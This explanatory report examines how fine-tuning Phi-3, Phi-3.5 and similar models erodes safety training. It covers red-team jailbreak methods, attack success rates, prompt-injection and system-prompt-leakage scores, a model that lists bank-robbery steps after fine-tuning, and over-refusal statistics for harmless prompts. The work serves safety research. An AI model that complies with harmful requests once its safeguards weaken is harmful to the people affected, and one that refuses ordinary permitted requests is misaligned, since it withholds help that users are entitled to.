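# Fine-tuning small language models such as Phi-3 and Phi-3.5: why it can produce unintended or harmful outputs

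## What are Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, and what does fine-tuning change in them?

Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 are families of small language models that Microsoft released in 2024. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, by computing how probable each possible next token is and picking one. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, which are called parameters or weights. The Phi models are small in that they have up to about 14 billion parameters, few enough for a model to run on one graphics card, a laptop or even a phone. Microsoft trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then published the weights so that anyone can train the models further. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task.

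Fine-tuning can have unintended effects. A company might fine-tune a Phi model on harmless customer-service dialogues and find that it refuses fewer dangerous requests than the version Microsoft published, or makes new mistakes. Microsoft trained the model to refuse such requests in an earlier round of fine-tuning, which helps explain how further fine-tuning can weaken those refusals.

### The models and their training data

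Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three text models: Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, Phi-3-small with 7 billion and Phi-3-medium with 14 billion. Microsoft trained the smallest on 3.3 trillion tokens of text and the other two on 4.8 trillion. Phi-3-mini scored about 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. That is close to the score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Phi-3-mini takes up about 1.8 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per weight, and Microsoft ran this version offline on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens per second.

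Microsoft attributes this performance mainly to the choice of training text. Its researchers filtered public web pages by "educational level" and added synthetic text, meaning text written by larger language models. They reasoned that a small network has limited capacity, so storing facts leaves less of it for reasoning. For example, they would remove the result of a football match on a given day from a small model's training data, though it might be useful to a very large model. This choice weakened the model's factual recall. On the TriviaQA recall test, Phi-3-mini scored 64.0, against 82.2 for Mixtral, a much larger open model that it roughly matched on MMLU.

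The Phi-3.5 series followed later in 2024. Phi-3.5-mini still has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on more multilingual text and more long documents, which raised its average on a multilingual version of MMLU from 47.3 to 55.4. It accepts inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, although its score on a long-document test fell from 94.3 at 4,000 tokens to 63.6 at the full length. Phi-3.5-Vision, with 4.2 billion parameters, also accepts images. The third model, Phi-3.5-MoE, is small only in the number of parameters it uses at a time, 6.6 billion out of 42 billion. It is a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token through 2 of 16 parallel sub-networks.

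### Why developers fine-tune them, and what has replaced them

A small general-purpose model is cheap to run but mediocre at many specialised jobs, and fine-tuning is the usual way to make it good at one of them. In July 2024 Microsoft opened a hosted fine-tuning service for Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium, which it later extended to the Phi-3.5 family. It suggested using the service to teach a model a new skill or to make the tone or quality of its answers more consistent. Its example of a new skill was mathematics tutoring, for which the education charity Khan Academy had been experimenting with Phi-3. In early results, Phi-3 did better than most leading models at finding and correcting pupils' errors.

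The sample data in Microsoft's fine-tuning guide show what a typical dataset looks like. Each example contains an instruction to act as a friendly, concise support agent for the Xbox games console, followed by a customer's question and the answer the developer wants. One customer has trouble with the Wi-Fi. Another asks whether Xbox is better than PlayStation, and the sample answer is a polite refusal to give an opinion. In this report, "benign fine-tuning" means fine-tuning on data like these, which contain no harmful requests or answers.

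Microsoft now recommends Phi-4 in place of Phi-3-medium, and Phi-4-mini-instruct in place of all the others. Phi-4-mini-instruct has 3.8 billion parameters, the same as Phi-3-mini, according to MSPoweruser's *Phi-4-mini, Microsoft's new next-gen small model, has finally arrived*. Microsoft added three Phi-4 models for step-by-step reasoning in April 2025 and shipped Phi-4 Reasoning Vision in March 2026. On devices, Microsoft is dropping the Phi name. Al-Joundi (2026), in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, set out a plan to replace Phi Silica, the 3.8-billion-parameter model inside Windows, with the 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct, starting with test users in late November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reported that Aion Instruct had also replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser.

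Microsoft's hosted service no longer fine-tunes Phi-3 or Phi-3.5. Microsoft scheduled all nine models of the two families in its cloud catalogue for retirement on 30 August 2025, and existing deployments return errors after retirement. GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, deprecated the same nine models in its own catalogue the following month (GitHub, 2025). By March 2026, Microsoft's list of models for hosted fine-tuning included Phi-4, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Phi-4-multimodal-instruct but no Phi-3, and the four open models that Microsoft lists for fine-tuning in its newer cloud portal include no Phi model. It may still be possible to fine-tune Phi-3 on machines rented from Microsoft, because the separate retirement list for models run that way does not mention Phi. Anyone with a copy of the published weights can also continue training the model on their own hardware.

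### From raw text to a released model

Microsoft trained Phi-3 in two stages. The first, pretraining, used nearly all of the data and computing time. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. Microsoft did this in two phases, first with mostly web text to teach general knowledge and language, then with a more strictly filtered part of that text plus synthetic material to teach reasoning and niche skills. A network that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on a page of exam problems.

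Post-training turns this network into an assistant, and for Phi-3 it had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of prompts and good answers. Microsoft's pairs covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, conversation, the model's identity, and safety.

The second stage was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which works with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Microsoft used outputs it did not want as the rejected ones. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to an answer. The training process keeps a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO, with probabilities $p_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

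$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy did. The larger the constant $\beta$, the smaller the shift that training needs to make, so the model stays closer to that copy. Unlike the formula for ordinary fine-tuning, the DPO formula includes the earlier model.

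Microsoft never published the base versions of Phi-3 or Phi-3.5, meaning the models after pretraining but before post-training. The names of all nine models in the retirement schedule end in "-instruct", and the technical report describes Phi-3-mini as "already chat-finetuned". Meta published both Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat, so a researcher who fine-tunes the chat version can check whether it has moved back towards the pretrained one. Nobody outside Microsoft can make that check with Phi-3, because every comparison has to start from the released model, which already has instruction and safety training.

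### The "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft gave an account of the safety part of post-training in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). Its teams went round the same five stages several times:

1. They assembled safety data. Some came from public datasets, for which they had GPT-4 write new answers, and some they produced themselves in response to weaknesses found earlier.
2. They trained the model on these data, mixed with general-purpose data, in both the supervised and the DPO stage.
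3. They ran a range of automatic safety and quality tests and picked the most promising versions.
4. They passed these to Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group independent of the trainers whose job is to provoke harmful output.
5. They listed the weaknesses that the tests and the red team had exposed, which set the agenda for the next round of data.

The red team posed as users who simply ask for harmful content and as users who try to get around the safeguards with encoded text or well-known "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety training. In both roles, the team tried single questions and longer conversations on subjects including phishing, hate speech, sexual content and violence. Software generated and scored many of the attempts, and staff checked the scores by hand.

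Microsoft measured the effect by running the models on the red team's prompts before and after several rounds of the cycle. Harmful content fell by 75% on average across the categories, a large improvement that still left about one harmful answer for every four before. The absolute rates in Microsoft's chart are higher than ordinary users would see, because the team wrote the prompts to elicit bad answers. Part of the safety data came from the red team's own findings, so the 75% figure is probably a better measure of progress on weaknesses Microsoft had already found than on new ones.

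Microsoft reports that the repetition mattered, and that several rounds dealt with many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can. A developer who later fine-tunes the model usually runs a single job, with no safety data in the mix and no red-teaming afterwards, although Microsoft advises developers to evaluate what they build.

Microsoft also compared versions of Phi-3.5-Vision with and without safety post-training, this time on image prompts. On VLGuard, a public safety test scored from 0 to 10 with higher scores better, the version without it got 4.66 and the released version got 9.10. The released model still complied with some requests it should have refused, such as reading certain kinds of captcha (the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots). In the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, Microsoft traces part of the problem to skills like text recognition that the model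 had picked up from "normal instruct tuning datasets". Harmless training data had therefore made some harmful requests easier to fulfil before any outside developer fine-tuned the model.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A model can reach a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so a useful test has to look at harmless requests too. XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts, does this. Two hundred of them are unsafe and most general-purpose models should refuse them. The other 250 are safe but may look dangerous on the surface, like a question about how to kill a Python process, where "process" means a running computer program. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is over-refusal. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* gives these results:

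| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma (7B) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3-mini failed to refuse 50 of the 200 unsafe prompts and refused 58 of the 250 safe ones. Its predecessor, Phi-2, refused almost no prompts of either kind. Microsoft had released Phi-2 without instruction tuning or safety training, so the contrast gives some idea of how much post-training contributes.

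Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which Microsoft interprets as a trade-off. But the table suggests that a model can do well on both counts, since Llama-3-Instruct refused more of the unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini did and about a tenth as many of the safe ones. The trade-off therefore doesn't fully explain why Phi-3-mini refused 23.2% of the safe prompts while refusing 75.0% of the unsafe ones. Its training had taught it to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones rather crudely.

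Researchers cannot tell why a fine-tuned model refuses fewer harmful prompts if they test it only on harmful prompts. Suppose a fine-tuned Phi-3-mini refuses 60% of them. It may have become worse at recognising harm, or it may have become less inclined to refuse anything. In the second case, it will also refuse fewer harmless prompts, and some users will find it improved.

### What the fine-tuning objective contains

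Supervised fine-tuning by an outside developer works in the same way as the supervised stage of Microsoft's own post-training. The developer supplies $N$ examples, each with a prompt $x_i$ and a target answer $y_i$ made up of the tokens $y_{i,1}, y_{i,2}, \dots, y_{i,T_i}$. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}\right).$$

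The expression inside the logarithm is the probability the model gives the next token of the target answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens of the answer. A token adds about 0.69 to the loss if its probability is 0.5, about 0.11 if it is 0.9, and nothing if it is 1. Most software divides the sum by the number of tokens, which changes its scale but nothing else that matters here.

The loss depends only on how likely the model is to produce the target answers. In the Xbox support example, it falls as the model becomes more likely to give the desired reply about Wi-Fi, regardless of how the model would respond to a request for help with a phishing email. If two settings of the weights reproduce the support answers equally well, but one refuses the phishing request and the other complies, their loss is identical, and nothing in the objective favours the one that refuses. The same is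 true of arithmetic, French, honesty about what the model does not know, and every other behaviour that the examples leave out, because the objective has no term for preserving them.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily destroy the model's existing behaviour. Training starts from the released weights and changes them in small steps, and much of the old behaviour survives because the weights stay close to their original values. But this is a by-product of the starting point and the step size, since the training objective does not include preserving that behaviour.

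Three settings largely decide how far the weights travel. Training software splits the dataset into batches and, in the simplest version, updates the weights after each batch by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{batch}}$ points in the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ is the size of the step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. With 1,000 examples, a batch size of 10 and three epochs, the software makes 300 updates.

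Microsoft's hosted service accepts between 1 and 10 epochs and batch sizes from 1 to 32. Developers set the learning rate as a multiple of the rate used in pretraining. Microsoft recommends trying multiples between 0.02 and 0.2, although the form accepts values up to 10. If a developer keeps the default settings, Microsoft's software chooses the values based on the training data.

The service also lets developers supply validation data, which are examples kept out of training and used to check the result. These examples have the same form as the training data and show how the developer wants the model to perform. A support-agent model can therefore do very well on validation while getting worse at handling dangerous requests, because the examples don't include any.

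### LoRA: training a small addition to each matrix

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion weights, and the most common training methods store at least two more numbers for each weight they train, which soon exceeds the memory of an ordinary graphics card. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns takes a list of $k$ numbers $x$ and turns it into a list of $d$ numbers, $Wx$. Full fine-tuning replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where the change $\Delta W$ has $d \times k$ entries and training can set each of them freely. LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices:

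$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \text{ is } d \times r, \qquad A \text{ is } r \times k.$$

The number $r$, the rank, is small, often between 4 and 64. The output becomes $Wx + B(Ax)$: the matrix $A$ squeezes the input down to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands these again to full length. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so that $W' = W$ and the model initially behaves exactly like the released one. (Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant, which acts much like a change in the learning rate.)

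The saving is easy to count. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives Phi-3-mini a hidden dimension of 3,072, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. A square matrix of that size has

$$3{,}072 \times 3{,}072 = 9{,}437{,}184$$

entries. At rank 16, $B$ has $3{,}072 \times 16 = 49{,}152$ entries and $A$ has as many, which makes

$$16 \times (3{,}072 + 3{,}072) = 98{,}304$$

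numbers to train, one ninety-sixth of the full count. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers, and each holds four such square matrices in its attention mechanism, the part that relates tokens to one another. Adding LoRA to all 128 of them means training about 12.6 million numbers, or a third of one percent of the model.

LoRA trains only a third of one percent of the model's parameters, but it can change the model's behaviour more than that share suggests, because the product $BA$ is a full 3,072 by 3,072 matrix and can alter every entry of $W$. The low rank of $BA$ means the change can respond to at most 16 independent patterns in the input, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. LoRA also minimises the same loss as full fine-tuning, which covers only the training examples.

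LoRA has one practical advantage for safety. If the developer stores $B$ and $A$ separately and keeps $W$, removing the addition restores the released model exactly. However, an addition fits only the model it was trained with. Al-Joundi tells most Windows developers that they don't need to do anything for the move from Phi Silica to Aion Instruct, but lists apps with custom LoRAs among the exceptions. Their developers will have to train again on a different released model, and what they learned about the old addition's side effects may not carry over.

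### How researchers put a number on harm

In most studies of fine-tuning, researchers run the same test prompts through the released model and the fine-tuned one and compare the answers. Thousands of answers are too many to read, so researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that grades each answer based on the request and a set of written criteria. Microsoft used GPT-4 as the judge in its internal safety tests.

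The most common summary measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The word "attack" is a little misleading, since the request is often a plain question with no trick in it. Papers also differ on what counts as compliance. Some count every answer that contains no refusal, while others count only answers that a judge model classifies as harmful. Phi-3-mini's attack success rate on the unsafe XSTest prompts was 25% by the first standard, and would be lower by the second if some of those answers were vague, evasive or useless.

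Other studies score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Usually, 1 means the model refused or gave a harmless answer, 5 means it fully served the harmful purpose of the request, and the scores in between mean partial compliance. Researchers then report the average score, the share of answers that scored 5, or both. For example, four answers with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 5 have an average of 2.5. Their attack success rate is 25% if only a 5 counts as success and 50% if 3 or higher does.

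Microsoft's own severity scale runs from 0 to 7, but the score at which an answer counts as a defect differs between its tests, so their defect rates can't be compared directly. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Phi-3-mini has a defect rate of 12.3% in conversations that try to talk it out of its safety training, where answers of severity 1 or higher count as defects. Its rate is 0.7% in conversations that ask it to continue harmful text, where only answers of severity 3 or higher count.

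The toxicity rate is the share of outputs that a classifier scores as hateful or abusive. The classifier, usually a small model trained for this one job, gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher picks a cut-off, often 0.5. A model can be dangerous without being toxic, for instance by giving polite and accurate instructions for a crime, and it can be toxic in reply to an innocent question. Ordinary fine-tuning can raise this rate too. Microsoft reports a score of 0.764 for Phi-3-mini on ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written hate speech and neutral statements. That score measures how well the model recognises harmful text in a prompt, so higher is better. It is not a toxicity rate, because it does not measure how often the model writes such text itself.

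## How much does ordinary fine-tuning change what Phi and similar models say?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a safety-trained model comply with many more harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), before Phi-3 existed, using Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. Stanford researchers generated Alpaca with an OpenAI model, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's roughly 15,000 examples. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images.

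Training lasted one epoch. For Llama, Qi and colleagues used full fine-tuning with the officially recommended settings. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful grade.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
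|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting figures for the same model differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message.)

Training Llama on Alpaca raised the number of fully harmful answers from 1 to about 53. The average score rose less sharply, from 1.05 to 1.79, so the model still handled most of the requests safely. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning got worse answers than requests in other categories, in both models and with every dataset.

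Openly harmful training data have a much larger effect. A small number of harmful examples removed most of the safeguards of both models. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) likewise describes safety as deteriorating under benign fine-tuning and worsening under adversarial training. Harmless datasets still matter because a developer who uses them has no reason to expect a problem.

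### Toxic text from Phi after one pass over Dolly

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, ran a similar experiment on the released versions of six small models from Microsoft, Meta and Google, including Phi. They trained each model on Dolly for one epoch, using LoRA and a single T4, an inexpensive graphics card available through Google's Colab service. Many hobbyists fine-tune models in much the same way.

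They tested the models with 2,400 prompts. Two thousand came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings taken from the web. Half of these were a random sample, and half had high scores for "severe toxicity". The other 400 came from a different test set, with 100 each on race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens in response, and a hate-speech classifier scored the text, with 0.5 as the cut-off for toxic.

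Meta and Google also published the pretrained versions of their models, so for those four it is possible to see how much post-training had reduced toxicity in the first place:

| Model | Pretrained | Released | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | not published | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not published | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
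| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

In Phi-3-mini the number of toxic outputs went from 84 to 159, and in Phi-3.5-mini from 94 to 154. Gemma-2B had the largest increase, 7.7 percentage points, and ended up more toxic than its pretrained version. Llama-2-7B barely moved. (The text of the paper puts its decrease at 0.1 percentage points, while the paper's own table shows about half a point. It makes no difference to the conclusion.)

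The six released models had toxicity rates between 0.6% and 6.3% before fine-tuning, and the range narrowed to between 5.8% and 8.8% afterward. Llama-2-7B started with the highest rate, so there was less suppression of toxic text for fine-tuning to undo. A large increase in a model's toxicity rate may therefore partly reflect how well its developer had suppressed toxic text before fine-tuning.

Hawkins and colleagues also compared the classifier's raw scores, without the 0.5 cut-off. They used a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for the difference between two models' average scores. They preferred this to an ordinary significance test because with thousands of outputs even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The estimated range excluded zero for every model except Llama-2-7B.

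More than half of the extra toxic text from Phi came in response to the most toxic prompts. On those, Phi-3-mini's rate went from 6.3% to 10.5% and Phi-3.5-mini's from 6.8% to 11.1%. On the random sample the increases were small, from 0.8% to 1.5% and from 1.2% to 1.4%. A user who gives the model ordinary text would therefore notice little. The prompts about particular groups are less reassuring. There are 100 per topic, so the figures below are both counts and percentages:

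| Topic | Phi-3-mini, released | Phi-3-mini, after Dolly | Phi-3.5-mini, released | Phi-3.5-mini, after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Gender | 5 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| Age | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Religion | 5 | 11 | 5 | 7 |

Toxic outputs increased in all eight comparisons. For the four topics together, they tripled from 13 to 39 for Phi-3-mini and roughly doubled from 14 to 29 for Phi-3.5-mini. The individual comparisons are much weaker evidence. The increase from 5 to 7 on religion, for example, might not recur with another hundred prompts. The rise for race looks more reliable because it is about the same size in both models.

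### What short continuations can show

This design is good at detecting a difference between two versions of a model. Both versions get the same prompts, the same classifier scores their outputs, and each version always picks the most probable next token, so the wording doesn't vary by chance. If the fine-tuned version produces more text that the classifier labels as toxic, the training caused the increase.

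It is harder to tell what kind of change this is, because the toxicity rate would rise if the model became either more ready to continue text or more prone to write abuse. A chat model may object to an offensive half-sentence or ask what the user wants, while a model trained on Dolly may be more inclined to finish the sentence.

The test also leaves out most of what people usually mean by safety. The classifier detects abusive speech aimed at characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or gender, so it would miss politely worded help with a crime. Like all automatic judges, it also makes mistakes. Fifty tokens is perhaps 40 words, too short for detailed instructions. Phi-3-mini's result on this test rose from 3.5% to 6.6%, but its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complies with, may have changed by much more or much less than 3.1 percentage points.

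Results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that fine-tuning can raise compliance with harmful requests far more than it raises toxicity. Training on Dolly raised the model's toxicity rate by about three points, much as it did for Phi-3-mini. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, also trained this model on Dolly with LoRA, but tested it on harmful requests. The released model complied with 0.7% of them, while all the versions trained on general instruction data, including the Dolly ones, complied with at least 34%. The two studies used different amounts of data and different settings, which may explain part of the gap. Still, Phi's refusals may have changed much more than its small rise in toxicity suggests.

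### Variants that other developers had published

Hawkins and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They picked two popular variants of each of the six released models. The researchers had not controlled how these variants were trained, and the makers often had not documented which data they used.

The four Phi variants gave mixed results:

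| Model | Toxicity rate | On the most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, released | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Moxoff-Phi3Mini-ORPO | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Phi-3-mini, "alpaca-style" classification variant | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, released | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-ITA | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| Borea-Jp | 3.6% | 6.1% |

Moxoff-Phi3Mini-ORPO, which users had downloaded about 3,000 times in the preceding month, wrote toxic text almost three times as often as the model Microsoft released. The classification variant's count of toxic outputs rose from 1 to 10 on the 100 prompts about race, although its total across all prompts looks harmless. Of the last two variants, whose names suggest Italian and Japanese, one wrote toxic text slightly more often and the other slightly less often.

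Llama-3.1-8B variants for different languages showed a similar pattern. On the most toxic prompts, the rate was 7.2% for the released model, 5.7% for a German variant and 10.2% for a Chinese variant. For both variants, the difference in the total was too small to be credible.

The purpose of the fine-tuning did not reliably predict the change in toxicity either. A version of Gemma-2-2B modified specifically to refuse less hardly changed, going from a toxicity rate of 0.6% to 0.8%, while a customer-support variant of Gemma-2B went from 1.1% to 2.4%. The first result also fits the point that toxicity and refusals are different things, since a model can stop refusing requests and remain polite.

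Two variants per model are too few to estimate how often fine-tuning outside the laboratory makes Phi more toxic. The laboratory result with Dolly is not a worst case, since one Phi variant had a higher toxicity rate, but some fine-tuning left the rate about the same. None of the variants' makers had published safety test results, so someone choosing between the Phi variants could not have known which was more toxic.

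### Phi-3-mini after training on cybersecurity data

Some training data fall between harmless and openly harmful. A security company that wants a model to analyse malware has to train it on text about malware, but may not want to weaken its refusals. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) studied this case in *CyberLLMInstruct*. They assembled 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers, of which 35% concern malware and 25% social engineering and phishing, and fine-tuned seven models on them, including Phi-3-mini. The answers describe attacks step by step and in pseudocode, but contain no working malicious code. One would expect fine-tuning on these data to do more damage than benign fine-tuning.

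The test followed a list of ten security risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. A tool called DeepEval generated attacks for 25 specific weaknesses and disguised each of them in 11 ways, for example by encoding the text or spreading the request over several turns. One OpenAI model wrote the attacks and another scored the responses, from 0 for completely vulnerable to 1 for fully secure. The scores for Phi-3-mini below are averages over five runs, according to ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*:

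| Risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (input that overrides the developer's instructions) | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Supply chain (compromised data, models or platforms) | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Data and model poisoning | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Improper output handling | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Excessive agency (acting beyond its permissions) | 0.86 | 0.38 |
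| Leakage of the system prompt | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Misinformation | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway output) | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The average of Phi-3-mini's ten scores fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Its misinformation score fell the most and its supply chain score the least, but all ten fell. The other six models also got worse in every category. Phi-3-mini was not the worst affected. Its score for prompt injection fell to 0.40, while that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

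The table contains fewer than ten separate findings. OWASP wrote its list for complete applications, with databases, plug-ins and suppliers, but the researchers tested bare models. They assessed the supply-chain risk only indirectly, through other categories. For "Data and model poisoning", which sounds like tampering with training data, they checked the model's output for bias, toxicity, illegal activity, graphic content and threats to personal safety. This row is the most comparable to other studies' tests with harmful requests.

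Phi-3-mini also took 17 minutes longer to complete the test after fine-tuning. ElZemity and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned model giving fuller answers where the original had often quickly refused.

ElZemity and colleagues report training for ten epochs, ten times as long as in the experiments with Dolly. The headline numbers also overstate how much this training improved Phi's usefulness. On an 80-question version of CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, Phi-3-mini's accuracy rose from 5% to 53.75%. On the full set of 10,000 questions, it rose from 4.8% to 19.18%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A model that scored 69% on MMLU should not score 5% here, and the most likely explanation is that the software failed to recognise its answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Phi learning to answer in the expected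 format, which makes it difficult to say how much security knowledge the developer would gain in return for the loss of safety.

### Rewording the training answers

The Kent researchers then tried to keep the technical content while changing how the data presented it. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, reword every training pair to add warnings about misuse, statements about legal limits and responsible disclosure, and an explanation of how defenders can use the information. Several commercial models had declined to reword the pairs because of the subject matter.

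They tried this first on Llama 3 8B and later on Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, but not on Phi. This time they used garak, NVIDIA's testing tool, which measures how often a model fails. For Llama 3 8B, the failure rate on prompt injection was 8.6% before fine-tuning, 63.2% after training on the original data and 4.5% after training on the reworded data. In six of the seven risks that garak covers, all four models failed less often after training on the reworded data than before any fine-tuning. The exception was misinformation, where Llama's failure rate rose from 14.9% to 72.9% with the original data and to 19.7% with the reworded data.

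These large differences suggest that the subject of the data was not enough by itself to cause the damage. The original answers complied with requests about attacks without comment, while the reworded ones treated the same requests with caution. But a model that has learned to attach warnings to its answers might also pass an automatic test more easily, even when those answers are still useful to an attacker. The "before" scores are also a little uncertain, because the references in the study by ElZemity and colleagues link to the pretrained versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, so the scores may not describe safety-trained models. This doubt does not apply to Phi-3-mini, because Microsoft never published a pretrained version of it.

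### Do newer models still have the problem?

Ordinary fine-tuning does change what more recent models say, at least with some data. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues reported on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight such models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the versions received the same short LoRA training on 1,600 examples. Three datasets contained general or coding instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one contained school mathematics problems and one contained medical exam questions. Two judge models assessed whether each version complied with 288 harmful requests, and they agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the LoRA versions.

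In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B how to rob a bank. The released model declined. After training on Alpaca, it began to list the steps, but it still declined when given the same amount of training on mathematics problems instead.

The wider results follow the same pattern. Across the seven main models (excluding one mixture-of-experts model), training on Alpaca raised the attack success rate by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. The median increases were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Training on mathematics or medicine changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning of two of the models on the three instruction datasets produced attack success rates between 41% and 84%.

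Some models were also much less robust before fine-tuning. As released, Mistral's Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of the harmful requests, and one of its fine-tuned versions complied with 91.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B started at 3.1% and rose to between 23% and 34% after LoRA training on the instruction datasets.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports milder effects from LoRA training on tasks with checkable answers. Only a Llama model with 1 billion parameters became more harmful on average. Two models with 8 billion parameters changed little, and a Qwen model with 4 billion, which had been rather harmful before training, improved. These results are compatible with those for mathematics and medicine, and they are evidence against the idea that all fine-tuning makes a model less safe.

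None of these recent experiments included a Phi model, and comparable before-and-after measurements do not seem to exist for Phi-4-mini, the successor to Phi-3-mini. The two models are the same size, but Microsoft trained them differently, so Phi-3-mini's numbers may not apply to Phi-4-mini. The evidence from other model families makes it likely that fine-tuning Phi-4-mini on general instruction data would weaken its refusals to some degree, but gives little basis for predicting by how much.

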